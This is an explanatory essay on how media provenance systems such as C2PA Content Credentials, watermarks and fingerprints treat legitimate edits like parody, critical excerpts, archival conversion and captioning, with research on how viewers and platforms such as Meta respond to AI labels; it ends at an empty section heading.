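# Media provenance controls and legitimate transformation: satire, criticism, archiving and accessibility

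## What do provenance controls do, and which changes to media are legitimate?

Media provenance is where an image, video, sound recording or text came from and what people did to it afterwards. Provenance controls are the technical systems and rules that record this history and, in some cases, attach consequences to it. Their makers designed them to counter forgery and impersonation, but they also affect people who alter media for lawful reasons. How much lawful alteration they discourage is disputed.

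Suppose a broadcaster signs and publishes a two-minute clip of a minister's press conference. A comedian replaces the minister's voice with a made-up speech. A critic takes a twelve-second excerpt and talks over it to argue that the minister dodged a question. A film archive converts the clip to a format it expects to be able to play in forty years. A volunteer burns captions into the picture for deaf viewers. Most people would find all four changes reasonable. But none of the new files is the one the broadcaster signed, and software cannot tell the comedian's version from a forgery just by comparing it with the original.

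### How a signed record works

The comparison uses a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from every byte of a file. SHA2-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different results, so nobody can realistically find two files with the same hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

A hash does not show who computed it, so the broadcaster also needs a digital signature. The broadcaster keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular company or product.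 Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website.

The main open standard for packaging all this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. C2PA calls the signed record a manifest and uses the name Content Credentials for manifests in public. Its white paper on the design (C2PA, 2025) divides a manifest into assertions (statements about the file), a claim that ties the assertions to the signer, and the signature. The standard lists 20 kinds of assertion and requires two. One describes actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other is the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to exact file contents. A manifest can also name ingredients, the earlier files that went into a new one. So the comedian, with software that supports the standard, could sign the dub as a new work with the broadcaster's clip as its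 parent.

Manifests usually travel inside the file, so a screenshot doesn't include them. Soft bindings, such as watermarks and fingerprints, make it possible to find them again. A watermark here is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound that survives a screenshot and carries a small identifier. A fingerprint is a value computed from how the file looks or sounds, so that similar files have similar values, and a database of fingerprints can lead back to the manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that people can strip embedded data, attackers can defeat watermarks, and fingerprint matches are probable rather than certain.

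An AI label is a notice to viewers that AI made or altered what they are looking at. A platform may base the label on a manifest, a watermark or the uploader's word, and the label often reduces an entire editing history to a yes or no.

Someone who runs the clip through C2PA's public checking tool can get one of three results. "Valid" means that the record is intact, though the signer may not be on C2PA's list of trusted signers. "Trusted" means that the signer is on the list. The third result is that the tool found no credentials. None of these results shows whether the minister told the truth. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

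### Who built the standard, and for what

Some of the early provenance work had nothing to do with AI. University of Surrey's *How to know where things come from* traces one line of it to ARCHANGEL, a research project that the national archives of the UK, Estonia, Norway, Australia and the US tried out as a way to protect the integrity of public records. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic set up C2PA in February 2021 to counter disinformation and online content fraud (C2PA, 2021). It merged two older efforts, one led by Adobe and one by Microsoft and the BBC. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe and Sony had joined the steering committee by January 2025, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

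C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. By mid-May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which tests whether a product implements the standard correctly and securely. This second figure is the better guide to how many tools have been shown to work. 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* describes traces of a separate Apple authentication feature in a test version of iOS 27.

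C2PA presents its standard as voluntary and neutral. Its guiding principles rule out value judgements on whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", make the signer's identity optional, and allow editing tools that do not support the standard, provided the record shows the gap. C2PA adds in its explainer that it does not intend a two-tier system in which unsigned media counts as less trustworthy. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain take the same position in *Content Credentials* (2025), noting that people may omit provenance data for privacy or because their tools cannot supply it.

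The July 2026 deployment guidance is in tension with this because it tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That may be sensible advice for a government press office checking its own files, but as a general habit it would produce the two tiers that the explainer rejects. The NSA had already warned that the public might adopt this habit without prompting once credentials became common.

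### Four levels of strictness

Toolmakers, platforms and governments decide what happens to a clip whose manifest is missing or no longer matches, since the standard does not specify it. Their choices fall into four levels.

The lightest control is a record that anyone may inspect, with no consequence for files that lack one. Fact-checkers already use such records. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a hidden SynthID watermark in the video, which showed that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools. An inspectable record places almost no burden on the comedian, the critic, the archive or the volunteer, unless it reveals a name that one of them wanted to keep private.

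Provenance controls can also include visible labels. C2PA (2026) reported in July that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. How much harm a label does depends on how specific it is. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick objects that a bare notice of AI use groups non-native English speakers and some disabled users with the people the label was meant to expose. A volunteer who used speech recognition to draft captions could get the same label as a forger.

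Provenance control becomes strict when files with missing or broken credentials are penalized with a warning or lower reach. All four people in the opening case would then be penalized, unless they have tools that can write a new manifest. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) described creators who must adopt credentials to rank well in social media feeds, and thought the burden would fall hardest on vulnerable groups. In its companion list of remedies, C2PA asks platforms to consider who can get the tools before they downrank anyone, and refers to future guidance on appeals. This is only advice, as C2PA has no power over how platforms rank content.

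The strictest level is a block or legal liability. In a report quoted by Masnick, the human rights group WITNESS imagines a government that makes journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Such a law would not require any change to the C2PA specification. C2PA's explainer describes a milder use case, in which a government requires advertisers and influencers to disclose retouched bodies and uses credentials to check that they comply. Some rules already reach this level. China's, for example, forbid people to delete legally required AI labels.

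Who sets the level matters about as much as the level itself. Toolmakers influence creators through defaults. The WITNESS report describes an imaginary documentary filmmaker who sends a sensitive clip "anonymously", although her production software attaches her account name to every export through a setting she has never opened. Toolmakers can also bind later editors. C2PA's guiding principles require that the standard let signers mark some information as not removable, and that compliant tools refuse to validate a file from which someone has removed it anyway. Still, a creator who dislikes one editing program can usually switch to another, while leaving a platform means losing the audience there. A state binds every toolmaker and platform in its territory at once, so a label required by law may burden a satirist more than a harsh ranking rule on one small site. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy,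 Identity and Trust in C2PA* also cautions that products built on the standard could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance.

### Telling a transformation from a deception

A legitimate transformation is a change to media for a lawful purpose, without intent to deceive. Four kinds are relevant here. Parody imitates a work to comment on it, and the related form of satire uses a work to comment on something else. Criticism takes part of a work to judge or dispute it. Preservation converts a work's format or repairs damage so that its content survives. Accessibility changes add captions, dubbing or audio description so that more people can follow the work.

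Each kind of legitimate change to media has a dishonest counterpart, and the two differ in what the maker intends, what the audience is likely to believe, and what harm follows from that belief. A comedian who imitates a voice with software wants listeners to know that the speech is invented, while a fraudster using the same software wants them to think it is real. Intent is hard to judge from outside, so in practice the distinction depends a good deal on what the audience is likely to believe, which changes with the setting. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) concerns an AI-made video of the US vice president, who really had asked for "another chance" at a summit. Viewers might take such a video as mockery on a comedy account, but many would believe it in a news feed, with the real remark fresh in their minds.

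An honestly labelled video can also become deceptive when someone else reposts it. An AI video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing was posted on Instagram on 16 October 2026 with AI disclaimers. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an account on X posted it twelve days later with the words "this isn't AI". The person who reposted the video is responsible for the deception, but that would be hard to establish under a rule that considers only the file.

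The critic's excerpt shows why harm should be read narrowly, as harm caused by a false belief. A fair twelve-second excerpt may damage the minister badly, but it does so by showing something true. Cutting the "not" from a sentence does harm by misleading viewers. The archive's case is nearly the reverse of the comedian's. Its viewers believe they are watching the broadcaster's clip, and for every purpose they care about they are right, although the converted file has a completely different hash. A dishonest archive would alter a few frames and blame the conversion. Captions can also mislead unintentionally. If a volunteer mishears "can't" as "can", the caption creates a false belief and needs correcting, but it would be strange to treat the mistake as fraud.

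### The argument over strict controls

The first argument for strict provenance controls is that they help counter fraud and impersonation. The NSA lists fake messages from company leaders and financial officers among the substantial threats to organisations. Detection software is an unreliable defence because, as the ACLU of Florida explains, a tool that can spot the marks of a fake can probably help someone erase them. Signing authentic media avoids this problem.

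Real footage also needs protection from people who falsely dismiss it as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery but did not say which images he meant. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that this leaves authentic recordings open to sweeping doubt. The journalism institute Poynter reports that human rights investigators have begun testing cryptographic methods on evidence of war crimes.

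Voluntary disclosure is not enough, because people who mean to deceive will not volunteer it. A missing record is a warning only if honest people nearly always supply one, and a penalty is one way to get them to. The Dell video strengthens the case for a requirement, since a disclosure that a platform had to keep with the video would have protected its maker too.

However, a broken match is poor evidence of deceit. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, from Starling Lab at Stanford, notes that photo editors routinely crop, adjust exposure and add captions, and that each of these changes a file's digital fingerprint without changing the truth of the scene. Young and colleagues expect advanced adversaries, such as nation states, to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints alike. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic, so a strict rule could penalise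 the real footage it was meant to protect. C2PA's harm assessment gives its top rating on every scale, including likelihood, to the risk of "implied falsehood", in which media without credentials is presumed false. That rating is a judgement by people who know the system well, not a measurement.

How well a penalty for missing credentials singles out deceptive clips depends heavily on adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 clips in every 1,000 are deceptive and that 19 of those lack credentials. If 90% of honest clips also lack them, the penalty catches 901 clips, of which about 2% are deceptive. If only 10% of honest clips lack them, it catches 117, of which about 16% are deceptive. Even then, about five in six of the clips caught are honest, and parodists, small archives and volunteer captioners are likely to be over-represented among the people who made them. The penalty would be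 much better targeted for video messages that ask a finance department to move money, because deception is far more common there and parody is rare.

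## What happens to signed media when someone edits it?

Any change to a signed file breaks the match between the file and its manifest. Editing software that supports Content Credentials restores the match by signing a new manifest for the edited file. Other software leaves the edited file with a manifest that no longer matches, or with none, and a checking tool then returns the same result as it would for a forgery. The result therefore depends far more on the editing software than on the reason for the edit.

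### Signing and checking

Suppose the broadcaster publishes a signed 60-second report on the minister's press conference. Under the C2PA specification, now at version 2.4, the broadcaster's software prepares the file in six steps:

1. It hides a watermark in the picture, if the broadcaster wants one, and then computes a hash over the bytes of the video. The watermark has to come first because it changes the picture. The calculation skips the space set aside for the manifest, because a file cannot contain a hash of itself. This hash becomes the hard binding.
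2. It writes the other assertions, such as the recording date and the name of the program that exported the video.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It asks an outside time-stamping service to sign a statement of the current time that covers the signature.
6. It puts the finished manifest into the file. It may also store a copy online, so that the watermark can lead back to it.

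The nested hashes make tampering detectable. If someone changed the recording date, the assertion containing it would no longer match the hash in the claim, and rewriting the claim to match would invalidate the signature.

The January 2026 edition of C2PA's specification sets out the order for checking a signed video. The checker finds the newest manifest (the "active" one), then examines the claim, the signature, the time stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it checks the assertions and the ingredients, and finally it computes a fresh hash of the video and compares it with the hard binding. After an ordinary edit in ordinary software, the video fails only this last comparison. The broadcaster's signature is still genuine, but it belongs to a manifest that describes the file before the edit.

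The time stamp matters because certificates expire. It lets a checker confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. C2PA expects such checks to remain possible indefinitely, which matters most to archives.

docs.rs' *ValidationState*, a reference page for the open-source C2PA library, defines one more result besides "Trusted" and "Valid" for a file that carries a manifest: "Invalid". The page describes "Invalid" as a manifest so malformed that software cannot read it. But a readable manifest whose hash does not match cannot count as "Valid" either, because that result requires the cryptographic checks to succeed. It has to fall under "Invalid" as well, so one word covers a corrupted file, a forger's splice and a volunteer's captions.

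According to C2PA's explainer, the software or hardware that did the work signs for it, so the signing key usually belongs to a program or device. On an edited video, "Trusted" means that a recognised program wrote the record, but a viewer learns nothing from it about the person who made the edit.

### How an edit gets into the record

When someone opens the signed report in a supporting program, the program checks the broadcaster's manifest and lists the original as an ingredient, along with the result of the check. It logs each change as an action from a standard vocabulary, such as "c2pa.opened" or "c2pa.edited". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide from the Adobe-led effort behind much of the open-source code, gives "c2pa.resized" as an example and shows how a program can separate what it did from what it copied from the earlier file.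 At export, the program hashes the new video, then writes and signs a new manifest, keeping the broadcaster's manifest in the file as history.

An edited file does not normally contain the original video, so a later checker cannot recompute the original's hash. Under C2PA, the editing program instead checks the original when it is imported and records the result. The file's history is therefore weaker than it looks, because anyone who views the edited version has to rely on the editing program's record that the original was intact.

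The reliability of a signed record of edits depends on the computer that made it. Young and colleagues point out that most desktop operating systems let the owner modify any program on the machine, including the one that writes manifests. A dishonest owner could have it sign a false list of edits. Certificates under version 2.3 and later can show how secure the signing environment was, and they expect platforms to differ over whether to display records from less secure ones. Hiding those records would make sense against forgers, but an honest captioner with a home computer would also lose the benefit of credentials.

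A supporting program can also remove information from the provenance record. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights group receives footage of police violence and removes the details of the person who filmed it. The program deletes the relevant assertion from the older manifest and lists the deletion in the new claim. The older claim still contains a hash for the deleted assertion, and the entry in the new claim lets a checker accept that the assertion is missing. The rules forbid redacting the list of actions or the hard binding, so an editor cannot use redaction to hide a cut. If the group does not want to change the footage, it can issue what C2PA's implementation guidance calls an update manifest, which changes only the record.

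A program that doesn't support provenance manifests either drops the manifest or copies the old one unchanged into the new file, depending on how it handles unfamiliar data.

Media edited in a tool that doesn't support C2PA can still be signed afterward. C2PA gives the example of an image that someone crops in a non-supporting tool and then opens in a supporting one. Whoever signs the new manifest implicitly vouches for the crop, even though no action records it. A volunteer could therefore caption a video in any program and then pass the finished file through a supporting tool. A forger could do the same, so a "Trusted" result is weak evidence of honesty.

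### One news video, five edits

The table shows how five edits affect the signed 60-second report, with the parody made in two ways. Results marked "Trusted" would be "Valid" if the new signer were not on C2PA's list. All results are based only on the manifest, not on watermarks or fingerprints.

| Edit | Checker's result | A dishonest edit with the same result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop and captions, supporting editor | Trusted, with the edits and the original listed | A crop that removes a key person, or a false caption |
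| Crop and captions, non-supporting editor | Invalid, or no credentials | A splice that removes the word "not" |
| Conversion to another format | Invalid, or no credentials | A conversion with a few altered frames |
| Screen recording | No credentials | A screen recording of a doctored version |
| AI-voiced parody, supporting editor | Trusted, with the AI voice listed if the editor records it | An AI-voiced hoax that the maker intends to pass off as real |
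| AI-voiced parody, non-supporting editor | Invalid, or no credentials | The same hoax |

The validation result depends on the editing software. If the volunteer crops and captions the video in a supporting editor, the new version is "Trusted", although the signer is now the editing program and the broadcaster's name has moved into the history. In any other editor, the same edits make the video "Invalid" if the old manifest survives. Captions in a separate file would avoid the problem because they leave the video's bytes unchanged.

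Format conversion gets the harshest result relative to how little it changes. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any re-encoding or recompression invalidates the hash, even when the picture looks identical. A faithful archive copy can therefore be marked "Invalid" while a falsely captioned version from editing software that supports the standard is marked "Trusted". Conversion software that supports the standard would avoid this by signing the copy and recording the conversion.

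A screen recording is a new file, so it does not contain the broadcaster's manifest. A checker gives it the same result as a phone video made without Content Credentials. This is the mildest of the bad outcomes, although some viewers may still assume that unsigned media is false.

The standard has added more vocabulary for the parody than for the other cases. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes an AI marking for each action, so a record can show a human-made original followed by an AI-made voice. "Regions of interest" can then mark which seconds of sound the AI produced. A new AI disclosure assertion covers the model used and the degree of human oversight, and Google has published a code template for it that requires the type of AI model. A comedian who used all of this would give the checker a far better account than the single word "AI" does. The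 record can also include the prompts, which some comedians may not want to publish. C2PA allows anyone to add their own kinds of assertion, so a comedian could add one that reads "parody", but a checker would have to be built to display it prominently.

If a comedian edits a signed broadcast clip and the software copies the old manifest across unchanged, the parody carries the broadcaster's name and an "Invalid" result, which makes it look like a clumsy attempt to fake a broadcast. The comedian is probably better off if the software drops the manifest.

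### Finding a lost record through a soft binding

When a file has lost its manifest, a soft binding may still lead to a stored copy of the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how a tool can decode an identifier from a watermark and use it to look up the manifest.

When someone edits a signed broadcast, a provenance lookup recovers the record of the broadcaster's original. The edited file has no record of its own, and its hash doesn't match the one in the original's record. The lookup is still useful because someone who receives a cropped screen recording could find out that it derives from a signed report and watch that report in full, which is often what a viewer of a critic's excerpt needs. But a badly designed tool could do real harm by showing the broadcaster's credentials next to a comedian's fake speech as if they applied to it.

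Watermarks can survive substantial changes to an image. Nemecek and colleagues put a 256-bit watermark into 500 AI-generated images and decoded it after compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot. They counted a detection when more than 75% of the bits were correct, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance in an image without the watermark. The lowest accuracy for any image was 90.2% after a 10% crop and 90.6% after the simulated screenshot. But they tested one of the strongest watermarks available, and only on still images. Filming a television with a phone is a harder test, and so is having five people edit a video in turn. Young and colleagues write that errors increase when a file collects several watermarks, which is likely for material that people remix with AI tools.

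An attacker who manages to copy a watermark from one video into another can make the lookup return the wrong video's history. An attacker who can query a detector without limit can use the results to work out how the watermark functions. The operator can prevent this by keeping the detector private, but then the volunteer and the comedian cannot use it to check what their own files will reveal.

Fingerprints fail in ways that matter even more to editors. According to Young and colleagues, they still work after format conversion and small changes, but they cannot recognise a shared component unless the two files are very similar overall. A ten-minute critique that includes twelve seconds of the report would probably not match it. A small edit can also reverse a clip's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Unrelated files can have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend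 that a person review possible matches. This review makes the method expensive, and video adds to the expense because the operator may have to store fingerprints for every frame as well as the soundtrack. Switching to a better fingerprinting method is also hard, because the operator may be unable to convert the old database.

Using a watermark to recover a file's provenance data also creates a privacy risk. Stripping a file's metadata used to be a reasonable precaution for anyone who wanted to pass on a clip without their name, but if a watermark leads to a stored manifest, a single lookup may reveal the name. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario that Masnick recounts could delete every visible trace of her account and still be identifiable through such a lookup. Redaction has a similar gap. The human rights group can remove a witness's details from the copy it publishes, but an earlier,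 unredacted manifest may remain in an online store unless the operator deletes it or restricts access. Whoever runs the store can also learn which files people are looking up, and perhaps when.

### What Microsoft's study concludes about combining the three methods

Young and colleagues examined what a checker could conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed favourable conditions, with signing in a secure data centre and databases that link every watermark and fingerprint to a stored manifest. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results and judged that 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed.

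All 20 require an exact hash match. In 16, the file still carries its manifest and the hashes match. In the other four, a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. An edited file can qualify only if somebody has signed a new manifest for it, and a fingerprint alone is never enough. Some of the 60 combinations are far more likely than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate.

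Unsigned honest edits fall into the other 40. If the archive's converted copy has lost its manifest but its watermark and fingerprint are still readable, both lead to the broadcaster's record, the hash does not match, and the study's result is "media modified", with low confidence. A forger who changed one word of the soundtrack could get the same result. For one of the rows, the study gives two possible explanations, a watermark removal attack or a "benign modification", and the three signals are not enough to tell which is correct.

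A screen recording that has lost both its watermark and a usable fingerprint is classed as "indeterminate". The study lists "probable watermark removal" as the concern with this result, which sounds like an accusation. But the cause can be more innocent. According to the study's flowchart, most files will get this result until credentials become common, because nobody signed them.

The study therefore recommends that public checking tools display only high-confidence results by default, and that weaker signals go mainly to forensic specialists. This would treat people who transform media fairly well. A converted or captioned video would get no notice, which is better than a warning that its maker cannot easily rebut. But a viewer of an actual forgery would also get no notice, even when the watermark had led straight to the original. If viewers grow suspicious of media without credentials,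 as the study also expects, tools might start to show when they could not establish a file's provenance, which would make the screen recording suspect again.

The study handles small AI edits better. In one scenario, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records the use of AI, and a crude label then leads viewers to dismiss the whole photograph as synthetic. The study proposes showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the region that changed, so that viewers can decide whether the edit matters. This would also help honest editors, because removing a speck of dust with an AI tool leaves the same kind of record as the attacker's edit.

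The analysis classifies possible outcomes but does not measure how often they occur in files that people have cropped, converted or shared. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, and one would expect it to favour the standard, so I would put more weight on the study's unflattering findings. One is that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot produce high-confidence results without secure hardware.

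### When the record and the watermark disagree

Checking a manifest's hashes and detecting a watermark are separate processes, so their results can contradict each other without either one reporting a fault. Nemecek and colleagues showed this in March 2026 by taking 500 AI-generated images with an AI watermark in the pixels and signing them with manifests that described an ordinary human edit and did not mention AI. Every manifest passed its cryptographic checks and every watermark remained detectable. The public Content Credentials checking tool displayed the one image they submitted as human-edited. Its only warning was about their home-made research certificate, and a certificate from a recognised issuer would have removed that warning.

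Nobody had to forge a signature, because a signature protects a statement from later changes but does not make it true. The specification did not require signers to disclose that AI had made the image, and it did not require editing programs to check for an existing watermark before signing.

The researchers then wrote a joint check that reads both signals and flags a file when the watermark indicates AI but a valid manifest doesn't mention it. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including those they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The conditions were favorable, since the test used only still images and one strong watermark, and the team controlled both the signing and the detection. If editing erased a weaker watermark, only the misleading manifest would remain, and the check would not flag the file.

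People who transform media honestly can produce the same contradiction by accident. The paper describes how someone could open a watermarked AI image in a supporting editor, adjust it lightly and export it with a credential that mentions only the adjustment. A comedian could do this with an AI voice track, or a volunteer with an AI-dubbed version of the news report, without meaning to hide the AI. The joint check would put both files in the category the paper calls "authenticated fake". Because the contradiction is evidence of an incomplete record and only sometimes of a lie, a platform that used the check would need to treat a hit as a reason to ask the uploader about the file.

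The paper also suggests making the comparison earlier, by having editing programs look for a watermark before they sign a file. That would suit honest editors much better, because the program could prompt them to add the missing disclosure while they still had the file open.

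## How do viewers and platforms treat media with labels or broken credentials?

An "Invalid" result harms an honest captioner only when someone acts on it, for example when viewers disbelieve the video or a platform recommends it to fewer people. A fair number of experiments have tested viewers' reactions, but the evidence on platforms is mostly their stated rules and complaints from people whose work those rules affected.

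### Honest media with damaged credentials

In the most direct test, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock feed modelled on Twitter. Each person rated the same nine images and videos twice, first in an ordinary feed and then in one where an icon on each item opened a panel of provenance information. They rated how far they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it, both on five-point scales. Most of the items came from the fact-checking site Snopes, so the researchers knew which claims were true.

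The panel worked well against doctored pictures. When it showed that an image was a composite of several others, trust fell by about 0.7 points and belief in the false claim fell by almost 0.9.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some items had damaged credentials. "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the item in a tool that does not support the C2PA standard, and "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately left these words unexplained, as a platform might. The table shows the average change between the first and second ratings.

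| Credentials | Trust, true claim | Belief, true claim | Trust, false claim | Belief, false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Damaged credentials lowered trust in all the media, which helped viewers judge false claims but misled them about true ones. The "invalid" mark reduced trust in honest items more than in deceptive ones, perhaps because viewers had initially trusted the honest ones more.

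Each kind of damage appeared on only two posts per feed, so the figures depend a lot on which posts the researchers chose. However, other participants saw the same posts with intact credentials, which provided a control. Trust in one honest news article dropped by 0.48 points more when its credentials were incomplete than when they were intact, and trust in another dropped by 1.13 points more when they were invalid. These differences are hard to explain by anything except the mark.

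Feng and colleagues think that viewers confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the image. One participant liked the colour change because it "indicated there could be a problem with the image", although the problem was with the record. Another wanted "incomplete credentials" changed to "unreliable source". The team tried three icon designs and four names for the feature, and found no significant difference among them.

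An honest captioner might do even worse today, because the kind of edit that led to the milder "incomplete" mark in the experiment can now lead to an "Invalid" mark.

The experiment did not include a parody, a critic's excerpt or a captioned video. Both doctored pictures in each feed were deceptive, so the experiment cannot show how viewers treat harmless combinations, such as a photograph with a logo in the corner. Feng and colleagues worry that creators who add logos may hesitate to publish on platforms that display provenance. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what creators do.

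### What an AI label does to belief, sharing and enjoyment

Viewers see AI labels much more often than warnings about broken credentials, and most of the newer research is about labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) has one of the better samples because it drew UK adults at random instead of using volunteers. Half saw a text with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether labels lower credibility at all, and the paper attributes some of the disagreement to volunteer samples.

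*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how feeds could credit the use of AI, describes an experiment on labels for AI-generated images. The labels made people less likely to believe the claims that the images illustrated, whether those claims were true or false, though the drop in belief is useful only for false claims. They also made people readier to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants seem to have judged claims by whether the image was labelled. A volunteer who illustrates an accurate health notice with an AI drawing would then lose credibility, and someone who puts a false caption on a real photograph would gain it.

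In a related pattern that misinformation researchers call the implied truth effect, people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works, so a platform probably cannot remove it with a help page.

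The effect of a label also depends on its wording. A process label describes how an item was made, for example "made with AI", while a harm label warns that the item may mislead. According to the research that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, both kinds reduce belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentions only AI has little effect on whether people intend to like or share them. Harm labels, or labels that combine the two, discourage sharing more. An honest process label would therefore do fairly little to limit the sharing of a comedian's work. A harm label would limit it much more, and a platform worried about impersonation has most reason to use that kind.

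Labels can also give a reason. In a study by Li and Lu that *Unspectacular Feed* cites, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher explained that it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. A human rights group that replaces a witness's face with a synthetic one could give the same explanation in its label, though this would not prevent all of the loss of trust.

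The evidence on enjoyment is thinner and unfavourable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when researchers presented them as AI-generated. The paper also cites 13 preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plans before collecting data) with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. These results make it less likely that audiences reward candour, at least in the short run.

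Many of these experiments show human-made material and change only the label. The EEG paper criticises this design because it cannot measure the effect of the item's real source. The design is useful for studying how viewers treat mislabelled photographs, though, and some photographers found AI labels on their own genuine photographs on Instagram in 2024.

### Satire that readers mistake for news

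Some satire works by looking genuine. Snopes drew criticism for fact-checking The Babylon Bee, a satirical site, as if its jokes were false reports. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) defended the practice, arguing that a fact-checker can usefully remind readers that satire is satire. They had also tested how readers respond to different warnings on inaccurate articles, including a warning that the article came from a satirical site.

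The satire label was "uniquely effective" among the warnings. Readers were less likely to believe or share the labelled stories, and they said they valued the warning. They also rated the source as less credible. This does little harm to a site that doesn't claim to report facts, but it could hurt a publication that mixes satire with reporting if readers also found the reporting less credible.

The drop in sharing is harder to judge. Some people share a satirical story because they believe it, and a label is meant to stop them. Others share it because it is funny, and the finding does not separate the two groups. It also does not show whether readers enjoyed the labelled stories less. A label above the headline may spoil a joke that depends on readers briefly believing it, and the painting experiment is at least a hint that labels can reduce enjoyment.

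The result also concerns articles and predates convincing AI voices. As with the Susan Dell video, a label on the original post would not inform people who see an unlabeled repost. Whether a government may require such a label is a separate, constitutional question.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, adopted broad AI labelling partly to protect speech. Its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, had considered a video of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, in which someone had looped a moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) explains that the clip did not violate the policy on manipulated media because the editor had not used AI. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media and leave it online.

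Meta introduced the "Made with AI" label in May, relying partly on uploaders' declarations and partly on industry-standard marks that AI and editing programs write into files. Photographers objected almost at once. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows a street scene in Istanbul that got the label after someone removed a speck of dust with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. The photographer Peter Yan publicly asked the head of Instagram why his picture of Mount Fuji had the same label.

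PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024) then tested which tools triggered the label and found inconsistent results. Adobe's Generative Remove, which also uses AI to delete objects, did not trigger it. Adobe explained that the tool was still in early access and would attach Content Credentials automatically once it became generally available. The label therefore depended on what the software wrote into the file and hardly at all on the size of the edit, which put photographers with the most transparent software at the greatest disadvantage.

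In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) notes that Meta kept the same criteria, so a photographer who used Photoshop still got the same label as someone who generated a whole picture. In September Meta moved the label into the post's menu for images only edited with AI, but kept it visible on AI-generated images. The second change addressed the complaint about edited photos much better because it distinguished them from generated ones. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied to the non-profit, acknowledges that minor edits had triggered the original label, which surprised many creators.

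A weakness of putting details behind a label is that few viewers are likely to open them. Meta counted over 1 trillion views of "AI info" labels on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, and just over 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more. That is about six actions for every 100,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on screen, so many of those viewers may never have noticed it. A comedian who records every step of a parody in a manifest should still expect almost no viewers to read that record.

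Instagram seems to be mislabeling photographs again. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (September 2026) describes reports that photographs were labeled "AI Content" after people removed the background in the design program Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabeled. The article suggests that Meta's system may be reading metadata or traces of processing, which would be much the same fault as in 2024.

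### Which platforms label AI media, and which keep the record

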